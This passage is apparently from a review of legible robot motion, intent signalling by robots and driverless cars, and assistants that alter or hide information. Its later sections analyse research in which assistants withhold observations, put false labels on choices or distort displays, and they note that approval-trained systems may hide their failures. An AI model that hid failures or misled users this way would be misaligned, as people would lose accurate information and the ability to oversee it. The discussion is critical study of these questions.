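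These results undermine the simple rule that a robot should exaggerate to be clear, but they do not refute the theory, because neither study used the optimiser to compute its exaggerated paths. The formula itself favours a straight path in some crowded scenes, such as when the robot is heading for the middle one of three goals and any bend would suggest one of the other two. Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several methods in a series of experiments and found that their relative merits depended on the design of the arm and on the measure of success. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues likewise warn that success in uncluttered scenes, where most of the research has taken place, does not guarantee success in cluttered ones. A robot's destination may also not be the most useful fact to reveal. *Intent Representation and Human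 Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares revealing the destination with revealing the side on which the robot will pass.

### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

In all the studies so far, the robot had its own goal, but in shared autonomy, which combines a person's commands with a robot's own actions, the goal is the person's. Someone with limited use of their hands might push a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a tissue. The robot infers from the joystick that they want the tissue and helps move the arm there. But if a cup stands next to the tissue, the person cannot tell from a straight movement which object the robot has chosen. They may keep pushing when they could let go, or notice a mistake only when the arm has almost reached the cup.

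Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm's movement reveal the goal that the robot has inferred. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner works out a whole path in advance, which is difficult when the user might push the joystick in a new direction at any moment. Liu and colleagues instead score one action at a time:

L(a) = log π(a | inferred goal) − log π(a | most easily confused goal)

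Here π is the robot's model of how a user would act with each goal in mind. The model assumes that users like to make progress and dislike effort. The score is zero if an action suits both goals equally well, and rises as the action becomes more characteristic of the inferred goal. The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of

λ × L(a) + Q(a)

Q(a) is the negative of the distance remaining to the inferred goal after action a. The weight λ sets how much clarity counts when the robot chooses an action. When λ is zero, the robot takes the most direct route.

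The two moves in the earlier example show how the weight λ works. With the simplest settings of the user model, moving straight towards the right goal has an L of 0.82 and a Q of −4, while moving sideways has an L of 1.18 and a Q of −4.47. The direct move therefore has the higher total until λ reaches about 1.3, after which the sideways move does. The real system considers only directions within a cone around the direct route, which also limits how strange its motion can look.

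The robot shows its confidence by how firmly it takes control. It starts by giving the user's command 60% of the weight and its own action 40%. As the arm gets closer to the inferred goal, and as the robot's confidence in that goal rises above 60%, the user's share falls towards a minimum of 20%. For example, if the robot's confidence is 90% and the remaining distance is 45% of the size of the workspace, the user's share is 45%. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

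### Clearer motion and less effort

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 people, who used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets very close together. The system paused halfway so that participants could say whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
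| Correctly identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With the direct route, people identified the inferred target little better than chance. A weight of 5 removed almost all the doubt and significantly reduced how hard people pushed the stick. A weight of 10 added little. It made the motion seem more intuitive, but some people found the robot too assertive and rated the collaboration lower.

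The rise from 54% to 96% may overstate how well people read the motion. They knew which target they wanted, so whenever the robot had inferred it correctly, they could answer correctly just by assuming the robot had understood. A test that included some wrong inferences would show whether people could recognise those too.

The second experiment measured what the clearer motion cost. Fifteen people used a game controller to guide a real robot arm towards one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. They made five reaches with a weight of 0 and five with a weight of 1, in random order. (This weight is not necessarily weaker than the 5 used in the simulation, because the balance between the two terms depends on the units of distance.)

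| | Direct motion | Legible motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control effort | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Task time (seconds) | 9.91 | 11.13 |
| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 5.28 | 8.17 |

When the robot made legible reaches, the user's effort fell by 27% and task time rose by 12%, both statistically significant changes. Liu and colleagues define effort as the average strength of the user's commands at each moment. Because the legible reaches took longer, total effort per reach fell by only about 18%.

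An extra 1.2 seconds could easily be worth it for someone who finds a joystick tiring, but it would matter more to a factory that repeated the movement thousands of times a day. The extra time would also depend on how the objects were arranged. These boxes stood in almost the same direction from the arm's starting point, which makes a direct reach unusually ambiguous and leaves a lot of room for improvement. In a less ambiguous scene, both the benefit and the necessary detour would probably be smaller.

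### Confident mistakes

The method is supposed to let the user relax when the robot has inferred the right goal and correct the robot sooner when it has inferred the wrong one. The experiments support only the first claim, because Liu and colleagues did not directly test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong.

They recognise that their method could make such cases worse. A legible movement makes a wrong inference easier to see, but a confident robot takes more control. The user's share of control can fall to 20%. At that point, pushing at full strength directly away from the wrong object would only slow the arm, which would still move towards the object at 60% of its full speed. The user's commands would also be evidence against the inferred goal, so the robot should become less confident and give back control. Whether the user could prevent the mistake would depend on how quickly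 this happened, especially because the robot's share is greatest when the arm is already close to the object.

Legibility might affect how people correct a robot as well as how soon they do it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, published in 2025, notes that researchers have hardly studied how legibility affects the nature and quality of human feedback.

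### Adjustable legibility

If people prefer different amounts of clarity, and the drawbacks of a detour vary from task to task, a robot needs more than one setting. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system with a single control that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for the most legible. A diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a finished output, generates a path for the chosen setting, and a second diffusion model turns that path into arm movements.

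A robot could set legibility high when it works with someone and lower when time is short. Shi and colleagues also suggest that ambiguity might be useful against an adversary. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* extends the mathematics of legibility to deceptive motion.

When simulated reaching for one of two blocks, the system always reached the correct one. Its motion became steadily clearer, by the researchers' own measure, as they raised the setting from −1 to 1. At the highest setting, it did about as well on measures of legibility as an earlier system that could produce only highly legible motion.

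No human observers took part, however. The observer model uses only the arm's position, not its speed. The settings come from ranking the example paths from least to most legible, so they show only the order of the paths. A person might notice a big difference between settings of 0 and 0.5 and hardly any between 0.5 and 1, as happened with the weights of 0, 5 and 10 in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

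## Which facts should a robot show, and by what means?

Making a robot's movement clearer helps only if it shows people something they need to know. At a table, that is usually the object the robot is reaching for. In a hallway, someone walking towards the robot needs to know which side it will pass on, and can already see that it is heading for the far end.

A signal about the destination can achieve little there, as the KL divergence between the robot's beliefs and the person's shows. Suppose the robot knows its destination and which side it will take. If the person already gives the true destination a probability of 99%, the divergence for the destination is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, which is the most any signal can remove. If the person has no idea which of the two sides the robot will take, the divergence for the side is ln 2, or about 0.69.

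### Passing in a hallway

For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot drove the opposite way, so the two kept meeting head-on. Each person did five trials of about 80 seconds, each with a different controller steering the robot.

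All five controllers compared 250 possible paths for the next three seconds, 20 times a second, and scored them for progress and safety. Four of them added a reward for making something clear:

- The destination controller rewarded paths that revealed which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller steered towards a point to the left or right of the far end. It used a side picked at random in advance and kept to it whatever the person did.
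- The adaptive-side controller predicted which side the person would take and signalled the opposite one.
- The momentum controller, known as Social Momentum, treated the person and the robot as two bodies turning around each other. The direction of the turn shows on which side they will pass, and its size shows how clearly. The controller rewarded paths that strengthened whichever turn had already begun.
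- The no-signal controller had no such reward.

In a hallway, a straight path best reveals the robot's destination and is also what an observer would expect. The destination controller therefore favored keeping the robot on a straight path when someone was coming towards it.

| Controller | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) | Early clearance (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
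| Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

"Early clearance" is how long before their closest point the two were already on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart.

People rated the destination controller least competent, although its score was not significantly below those of the fixed-side and no-signal controllers. They also moved most abruptly with it, and their average acceleration was significantly higher than with any controller that signalled a side. One participant said the robot "ignored my location".

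The momentum and adaptive-side controllers did best overall, and people rated both significantly more competent than the other three. People moved more smoothly with the fixed-side controller than with no signal, but they didn't consider it any more competent, and one complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". People welcome a clear signal less if it shows that the robot is about to take the side they were heading for.

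Participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, but these ratings did not differ significantly between controllers. The question may have been a poor one, because the robot always went to the other end of the hallway. Either way, the study provides no direct evidence that any controller made the robot's intentions easier to understand.

Goyal and colleagues later looked for such evidence in the recorded movements, and the last two columns of the table show the results. They interpret early clearance as a sign that people worked out the passing side sooner. However, clearance grows when either party moves aside, so if the robot swerves early, even a person who walks straight ahead without looking at it will have early clearance. The momentum controller swerved earliest and widest, so people may have preferred it because it got out of their way,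 whether or not they understood its plan. Goyal and colleagues accept that the two effects are hard to separate.

The fixed-side controller does help to rule out another explanation, that people liked a robot that followed the local custom. With this controller, the person and robot passed on the customary side only about half the time, compared with 76% for no signal and 81% for the destination controller. Yet people moved more smoothly with it than with either of the others. To separate the effect of clarity from that of giving way, researchers could have a robot move aside by the same amount at the same moment, with and without an earlier signal such as a light.

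### When the person is distracted

A robot can model a pedestrian's inattention as a number that divides the difference in cost between possible explanations of the robot's path. Suppose the path fits passing on the left better than passing on the right by 2 units of cost. An attentive person, with an inattention of 1, gives the left a probability of 88%. For a distracted person, with an inattention of 4, the difference shrinks to 0.5 and the probability falls to 62%. By this model, the robot has to move more obviously to make a distracted person equally sure.

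Goyal and colleagues expected a signal to matter more to distracted people, who would do less to avoid the robot themselves. In their second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used the momentum, adaptive-side and no-signal controllers. Participants walked at 0.96 metres a second, compared with 1.11 in the first study, and reported about twice the mental demand.

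People still moved differently depending on the controller. They accelerated significantly less with the momentum controller than with no signal. Early clearance was 2.35 seconds with the momentum controller, 1.78 with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 with no signal. But their ratings of the three controllers no longer differed significantly, so a designer who relied on the ratings would conclude that the signals had made no difference.

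This may be because, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, people respond to movement at the edge of their vision without thinking about it. Another possible reason is that a robot that moves aside helps someone who has barely noticed it. In either case, the person would have little to report in a questionnaire.

The study found no sign that distraction changed the benefit of either signal, so it does not support the prediction that distracted people gain more. The distraction was not severe, since 91% of participants answered every question correctly. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres a second, about a third of walking speed, so people could safely give it less attention than a faster machine would require.

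### Body movement, lights and words

A robot that cannot make its plan clear by moving can use lights, a screen or speech. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared these channels and body movement on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten of 78 short videos in which the robot was about to turn, start moving, pass a pedestrian or meet one at a crossing. Before acting, the robot leaned or gestured with its body, showed lights or text, spoke, combined several of these, or gave no signal. For each video, people picked the robot's next action from six options.

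| Signal | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Some of the advantage of words comes from the design of the test. The text and speech used phrases such as "turning left", and "Turn Left" was one of the possible answers. The researchers enlarged the screen in the videos, and viewers did not have to listen over traffic. The body movements had not been optimised for clarity. The result shows that words can convey a plan precisely to someone who sees or hears them and knows the language, but not that they would work best on a busy pavement.

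People's confidence did not match their accuracy. Without a signal, they did no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled their accuracy but reduced their confidence to about 4.2. A silent robot could therefore be more dangerous than a puzzling one, because a pedestrian who is confidently wrong may step into its path instead of waiting.

Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not make predictions more accurate than text or speech alone, though it raised confidence slightly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may have to work harder to follow several signals at once. There was also little room for improvement above 88%.

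In other videos the signals conflicted. For example, the robot might lean left while its screen showed a right turn. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, especially when the robot's body contradicted its lights or words, but no less confident than when the robot gave no signal. Their trust fell only slightly, and no difference in trust between conditions was statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues had expected conflicts to do more damage. The small effect on trust isn't reassuring, because a robot with conflicting signals may well be faulty, and people ought to trust it less.

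### From video to a museum

A robot's signals look clearer on video than in person. For *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues ran almost the same test online with 97 people and in a Munich science museum with 139. A wheeled robot communicated either through a strip of coloured lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which could speak, point and turn its head. The five messages were that the robot was working normally, was seeking attention, was about to turn, had an error, or was blocked by an obstacle.

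On average, people interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online and 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. The museum had noise and other visitors, and people watched from different angles in groups of 5 to 30. The study cannot show which of these mattered most, but it suggests that the high scores for text and speech in Cohen and colleagues' videos would also be lower in a public place.

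With the two settings combined, the humanoid had the advantage in all three of the messages that the researchers compared directly:

| Message | Humanoid | Lights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for attention | 85% | 39% |
| Error | 91% | 77% |
| Turn | 77% | 33% |

Lights worked best for an error, probably because people already associate red with a fault. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are equally effective for such messages, but in their test the humanoid did significantly better. The moving yellow light for a turn was based on a car's indicator, but most people did not recognise it on an indoor robot.

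Even the 77% who recognised the humanoid's turn signal may not have known which way the robot would go. The answer, "announced to turn", didn't include the direction, which is what someone about to cross the robot's path most needs to know.

The scoring has a similar problem with the blocked robot. When it showed red lights much like its error signal, 77% of people said it was reporting an error, which counted as correct. That fell to 54% when the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked someone to clear it, and to 28% when it gestured without speaking. But someone who heard the request would have known how to help, even if they answered that the robot "tried to get attention", whereas the red lights showed only that something was wrong.

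### Displays on driverless cars

Many people see a car on the street at once, and they need different facts. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications and found broad agreement that a car should show what it is doing or about to do, but should not tell pedestrians what to do. An instruction to cross may suit one pedestrian and endanger another who sees the same display. In experiments, though, pedestrians have sometimes preferred instructions. Researchers still disagree about whether cars need displays at all, since people mostly judge a car by how it slows and stops.

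Each channel also has practical limits. People have to learn what abstract lights mean, text requires a shared language, and noise can drown out a sound. A screen is visible only from certain angles, as *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024) points out. Projecting lines or arrows on the road could make a message visible to several people and show exactly where a car will go. Jaguar Land Rover has demonstrated a vehicle that projects lines to indicate its turns. But bright light or bad weather can make a visual signal hard to see, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols for projected lighting. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Schreiter and colleagues tested projection, so their results don't show how it compares with speech or ordinary lights.

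Waymo's cars already use a display in public. In the Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025), Powell, who leads the company's user-experience team, explains that movement was not enough. A car can edge forward at a four-way stop to show that it is about to go, but it has no such movement to use when it has stopped to let someone cross. Pedestrians told the company that this was when they felt unsure.

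Waymo therefore uses the lights in the car's roof dome, which originally showed riders' initials to help them find their car. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages: moving grey and white rectangles mean the car is yielding, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means someone is crossing. According to Waymo (2023), another symbol warns other road users that a rider is getting in or out. A cyclist about to pass the car needs this warning, unlike a pedestrian in front of it.

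Powell says that the signal at stop signs should tell pedestrians both that the car has detected them and that it is okay to cross. The second message comes close to the instructions that most reviews advise against, because the car cannot guarantee that every other driver will stop. Powell acknowledges that people often cannot tell whether such a display describes what the car will do or what they should do.

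The evidence that pedestrians understand Waymo's signal is thin. The company tested different signals with people on its office roof and studied how pedestrians reacted in the street, but Powell gives no figures and does not consider the problem solved. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a more general survey, found that 84% of respondents thought a display made a driverless car's intention easier to understand, while 12% thought it made it harder. The survey measured opinions, and a person can find a display clear and still misread it. The US Department of Transportation summarises research in which training improved people's understanding of every display tested, but most pedestrians will get no training before they encounter one.

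The screens inside Waymo's cars provide better evidence of misunderstanding. An early version drew surrounding traffic as the points measured by the car's laser sensors. Lasers reflect only from surfaces facing the car, so other vehicles looked incomplete, and riders concluded that the car could not see well. Waymo's engineers knew that it could see much further than the display showed, and the company replaced the points with solid shapes. It later added traffic cones because riders worried whether the car understood roadworks, and Powell says people still mention the cones as a reason they trust the car.

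Riders had formed a false belief from faithful sensor data, and they probably formed a more accurate one from an altered picture. This is the basic idea of ASE, although Waymo arrived at it through interviews and trial rides. But the company's aim was to increase trust, which can also rise for bad reasons. For instance, the buildings on the screen come from Google Maps, so a rider could easily believe that the car is detecting every building it displays. To find out whether riders believe this, researchers would have to ask them what the car can see as well as whether they trust it.

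Mercedes-Benz uses turquoise lights to show that its automated driving system is on. The lights help a police officer decide whether a driver who is looking at a phone is breaking the law, but a pedestrian can learn very little from them about whether the car will stop.

### What the person can see

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) notes that external displays may work less well for distracted pedestrians, who can miss or misinterpret them. A robot could try to work out what a person can see and move accordingly.

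*In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers the width of a person's view from what they do. Suppose a cook's view is equally likely to be 30 or 90 degrees wide, and an onion lies 30 degrees to one side, where only the wider view includes it. Suppose also that a cook who sees the onion picks it up 80% of the time, and one who doesn't see it walks past 90% of the time. If the cook walks past, the probability of the narrow view rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The inference depends on the cook needing an onion, so the robot has to infer the task as well.

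The system then adjusts the robot's ordinary choice of action. It gives each action a score:

−log(probability under the ordinary policy) − w × (expected fraction of the next few moments in view)

The robot takes the action with the lowest score. A positive weight w makes it favor actions that keep it in view, and a negative weight makes it favor actions that keep it out of view. For example, the ordinary policy might give one route a probability of 60% and another 40%, with the robot in view for a quarter of the first route and three-quarters of the second. With a weight of 1, the routes score 0.26 and 0.17, so the robot takes the second route, where it is more visible.

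Twelve people tried the system in two computer games that hid everything outside a view of 30 or 60 degrees. In a cooking game, they completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with a robot that stayed in view and 3.17 with the unadjusted robot. The game's rules partly explain the size of the gain, because participants could choose to look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it, so a visible robot gave them more options. They also completed more subtasks with a robot that avoided their view (5.67) than with the unadjusted one, which suggests that visibility was not the only cause.

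In a driving game, participants seemed to do worse when the other cars stayed in view. They had 1.42 collisions per session when the cars moved into view, 1.25 when the cars did not adjust to the participant's view, and 1.17 when the cars moved out of view. With 12 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance. However, seven participants liked the cars that stayed out of view best, and the group rated those cars as significantly more helpful than the unadjusted ones. The cars that stayed out of view often did so by speeding up, which left the road clear. A driver has little need to see a car that could be somewhere else, unlike a cook, who needs to know what a partner is carrying.

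## Can a helpful assistant have reason to hide or distort information?

A driver can do well without seeing every car, and a player can do better with an inaccurate instrument. In the lunar-landing game, ASE made the indicator exaggerate the lander's tilt, and players kept the lander more level. Reddy and colleagues describe such changes as a way to "trick" a person into a correct estimate.

Judging a trick like this is easier if we ask separately whether the signal is accurate, whether the belief it produces is accurate, and whether the person consented. The laser points on Waymo's early screens were accurate sensor readings, but riders drew a false conclusion from them. The lander's indicator was inaccurate, but if ASE's user model was right, players drew a true conclusion from it. A designer could use either display with or without the person's consent.

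ASE's objective covers only the accuracy of beliefs about the state. A player who correctly thinks that the lander leans 10 degrees may also wrongly think that the indicator matches the lander. The KL divergence does not count that mistake, because how the assistant sets the indicator is not part of the state.

### When the person learns to read the dial

Suppose a player perceives only 70% of the tilt an indicator shows. For a true tilt of 10 degrees, the assistant sets the indicator to 10 / 0.7, or 14.3 degrees, and the player perceives 10. If the player then learns to read the indicator correctly but the assistant keeps its old user model, the indicator still shows 14.3 degrees. The player would perceive the true tilt without the assistant, but with it overestimates the tilt by 43%.

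ASE refits its user model after every attempt but keeps the old records, so the error fades slowly. Suppose ten attempts date from before the change and five from after it, and the fitted value is the average. The assistant then assumes that the player perceives 80% of the tilt, so it shows 12.5 degrees, still 25% too much. After ten attempts since the change, the error is 18%. The assistant could give recent attempts more weight, but its estimate would rest on less data.

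Reddy and colleagues say that adaptation tends to help, but they report no test that isolates its effect. In the lander study, each player had ten assisted attempts of ten seconds each, which left little time to adapt. Their claim may still be right for that game, since a player who overestimates the tilt will fire a thruster early, which is less dangerous than firing late. Also, as long as the correction works, the player's estimates are accurate, so the player has no reason to adapt.

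The risk is greater for someone who also practises on an ordinary dial and then applies the new habit to the altered one. But someone who uses only the altered dial never sees the results of misreading an ordinary one, so they may be no better at reading ordinary dials after a year than they were at the start.

### An assistant with the same goals

The tilt indicator distorts information to make a person's belief more accurate. An assistant whose only goal is the person's success might also withhold information and leave them knowing less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when withholding information would be the best choice.

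In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to learn this from what the person does. In the partially observable version, each sees only part of the world and can act in ways that change what the other sees. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and actions. A pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward. Since the assistant has no goals of its own, anything it hides when both follow an optimal pair is for the person's benefit.

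An action *interferes* with the person's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the first from the second. For example, an exact temperature is more informative than the word "warm", because a person can convert 25 degrees to "warm" but can't recover the exact temperature from the word.

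By this definition, the exaggerated tilt indicator does not interfere. Anyone who knows the rule can turn 14.3 degrees back into 10, so the altered reading contains as much information as the true one. An assistant can therefore distort a signal without interfering, as long as it hides no information. The definition can be too strict. An assistant that stops a person from seeing which version of Linux a computer runs has interfered even if the person already knows the version. Emmons and colleagues consider this a minor flaw because none of their examples depends on it.

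An assistant that shares the person's goal often has reason to be open. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote computer where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person doesn't run it and earns nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and earns half a point on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas a system trained on human approval may gain by hiding them.

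### Hiding the wrong options

In the logging example, the person could learn everything the assistant knew by reading the log. Emmons and colleagues prove that in such games, where the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes, but this is not guaranteed when the assistant has private information.

Suppose a person asks a computer to list the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Only some of these versions are compatible with the person's other software. An assistant knows which ones, but it can't tell the person and can only remove versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list has a one in four chance of choosing the compatible version. If the assistant removes the other three, the person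 is certain to choose it.

In this example, every optimal pair requires the assistant to interfere. The person can take the list at face value and install what they see, without knowing about the interference.

The incentive disappears if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages that take no time or effort, because it can then show the whole list and say which versions are compatible. Real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text. Similarly, the phone that names one object at a time for a blind person leaves out most of what it detects to avoid burdening the listener.

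Whether the shortened list hides information also depends on what the person knows about the assistant. Someone who knows nothing about it only loses information, because they no longer see which other versions are available. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions loses the same information but also learns that every version left on the list is compatible.

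Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if the assistant could have followed another policy that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate rewards but gave more information to a person who knew the policy. Removing the incompatible versions does not interfere in this sense.

They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the policy does interfere, and replaces that policy with a more informative one that has the same effects. The person can ignore the extra information and still earn the same reward, by converting each new observation into the less informative one they would have received before and acting as they would have acted on that.

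But there can be infinitely many policies, so replacing each one with a more informative one might never end. The proof avoids this by choosing, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the state on average. Such a policy exists because the expected reward and the person's uncertainty both change continuously with the policy, which ensures that some optimal policy reaches the minimum. A more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal and would leave the person even less uncertain, which contradicts the choice.

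The theorem does not guarantee that real people would play their part in such a pair, because they may have to interpret observations in ways no one would think of.

### Offering a false choice

An assistant may also distort what a person sees to find out what they want. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a person chooses one of two computers to run a job. Some computers are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs). The person cares a lot about which kind they get, and a little about whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference and must later choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer for the person.

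Suppose both of the computers on offer have CPUs. If the assistant displays them honestly, the person picks their favourite make and earns 1 point, but the assistant doesn't learn whether they would prefer a GPU. It has to guess later, and a correct choice is worth 10 points. If the two preferences are equally likely, the person earns 6 points on average. If the assistant instead labels one of the computers as a GPU machine, it learns from the person's choice which kind they prefer. They get their favourite make of CPU only half the time, but the assistant then chooses correctly, and the average total is 10.5.

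The false label is useful only because the person picks what they like best. They could instead use an honest choice as a code, where picking the first computer means "I prefer GPUs" and picking the second means "I prefer CPUs". That would also earn 10.5 points without deception, but people would be unlikely to do it unless they had agreed on the code beforehand.

The incentive also disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough, because the person has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is reasonable when there is only one decision to make, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, for which constant questions would be a burden. However, the person also loses half a point on average from the false choice in this example, without knowing it. A single question about a lasting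 preference could easily be a smaller burden than that loss.

### Simplifying a choice

An assistant may do better by hiding information from a person who makes mistakes, even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues use the same kind of error model as Reddy, in which the person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(β × its expected value). A higher β means fewer mistakes.

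In their example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth nothing. The better one is worth 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. Someone who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 points. With β = 1, the results are:

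| | Full manual | Short summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a correct choice when it is worth 7 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Chance of a correct choice when it is worth 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Average points | 3.86 | 3.93 |

The summary scores slightly higher than the manual because the manual shows people when little is at stake, and in the model they then choose carelessly. If people made the wrong choice 10% of the time whatever the stakes, both documents would score 3.6 points and the assistant would have no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misinterpret the manual because it is more complicated, but complexity plays no part in the calculation.

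The manual is also better for people who make a lot of mistakes. With β at 0.25, they earn 3.26 points with the manual and 2.92 with the summary, because learning that 7 points are at stake greatly improves their odds of choosing correctly. The summary's advantage shrinks towards zero as people approach perfect accuracy. (Emmons and colleagues' general statement for very accurate people has a backwards inequality, but their proof supports this conclusion.) The conclusion holds only if the extra information concerns how much better the best option is. If it could change which option is best, very accurate people would do better with it.

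The assistant still has this incentive when it can communicate the values, because the incentive comes from the person's errors. For any finite β, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is a game in which every optimal response to those errors involves interference, even by the definition for whole policies. A person who knew exactly what the assistant was doing would still score higher with the summary.

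### How much should the assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding has a benefit and a drawback. A person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first score for every product, and the assistant sees the second score for some of them. The assistant cannot speak, but it can hide products, and the person never chooses a hidden product. Whatever number of products the assistant hides, its best choice is those with the lowest second scores, counting any score it hasn't seen as 0.5.

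They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself, even though it could see only two of the scores. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted the person's knowledge. An assistant that could see no scores did worse with each product it hid, while one that could see more scores had reason to hide more products.

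Extreme cases make the tradeoff easier to see, and basic probability gives their averages. In this table, a careful person always takes the visible product with the best first score:

| Products hidden | Careful person, assistant sees no scores | Careful person, assistant sees all five | Random choice, assistant sees all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
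| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the assistant in this game could tell a careful person the five scores it sees, the average would rise to 1.48, which is better than any amount of hiding achieves.

The simulation had no human participants, and its model of a person doesn't account for why a product might be missing. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

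### Telling people how a display is altered

Interference leaves people with less information, but it does not have to give them false beliefs. Suppose a machine has a fault on 10% of days, and an assistant reports half of these faults and hides the rest. On a day without a report, someone who thinks the assistant reports every fault will be certain that the machine is working. Someone who knows the assistant's policy will put the chance of a fault at about 5%, because 95 days in 100 pass without a report and the machine has a fault on 5 of them. This belief is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, though it is less certain than it would be if the assistant reported every fault.

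Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A person who knows how the game works and what policy the assistant follows can treat the assistant as part of the environment and apply Bayes' rule. If the policy changes between tasks, they also need to know how it changes. If they don't know the policy exactly, calibrated probabilities for the possible policies are enough. This is why Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception".

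The result sets a high standard for disclosure. A notice that a display "may be altered" doesn't tell people how to interpret what they see. Reddy and colleagues mention the warning on car mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear. It gives the direction of the error but not its size.

Even an exact rule can mislead someone whose perception is biased. Suppose the assistant tells a player who perceives only 70% of the tilt that the indicator shows 1.43 times the true angle. When the lander leans by 10 degrees, the indicator shows 14.3. The player perceives this as 10, divides by 1.43 and concludes that the lander leans by 7 degrees, the same mistake they would have made with an unaltered indicator. The proof assumes a person who reads observations correctly and applies Bayes' rule, but ASE is meant for people who do not. A more useful notice would also explain that the indicator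 exaggerates because this player tends to underestimate tilt, so they should respond to the angle as it looks to them.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they interfere and let people override the interference. A switch between the true and altered tilt would do this for the lander. In the driving game, the software could mark the frames it has predicted. Disclosure is harder when the user model is a neural network, because nobody can state its rule in a sentence, and any explanation may be out of date once ASE refits the model.

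### Motion that misleads

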